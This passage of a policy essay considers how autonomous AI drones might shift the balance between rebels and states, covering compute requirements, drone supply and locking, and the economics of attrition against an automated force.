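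Rebels could also use AI drones if the useful AI fits on a small, cheap computer. Governments own refineries, airfields and power lines that a simple drone can recognise, whereas a drone that hunts rebels has to pick out people who look like civilians. Autonomy may therefore help rebels attack before it helps the state identify them. If the best systems need a large datacentre instead, the companies and governments that own the datacentres will decide who can use those systems. Amodei expects this second case, and it is the one in which Forethought considers exclusive access most dangerous.

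Rebels also need a supply of drones and parts. Myanmar's rebels lost much of their advantage when China restricted drone exports. Capturing the state's drones might not make up for such a loss. Myanmar's rebels could use the artillery they captured, but a manufacturer could lock a drone so that it works only for its original owner. Rebels could still strip a locked drone for motors and batteries, but they would gain less from each victory.

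An automated force would also make it harder for rebels to win by exhausting a stronger opponent. Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000 because enough Israelis had decided that staying was not worth about 17 combat deaths a year. If rebels fighting an automated force destroyed 100 drones a day at $10,000 each, the state would lose $365 million a year but no soldiers. A rich country could afford that for decades. With no soldiers to kill, rebels might attack other targets that mattered to the government, including power stations, drone technicians and civilians in its cities.
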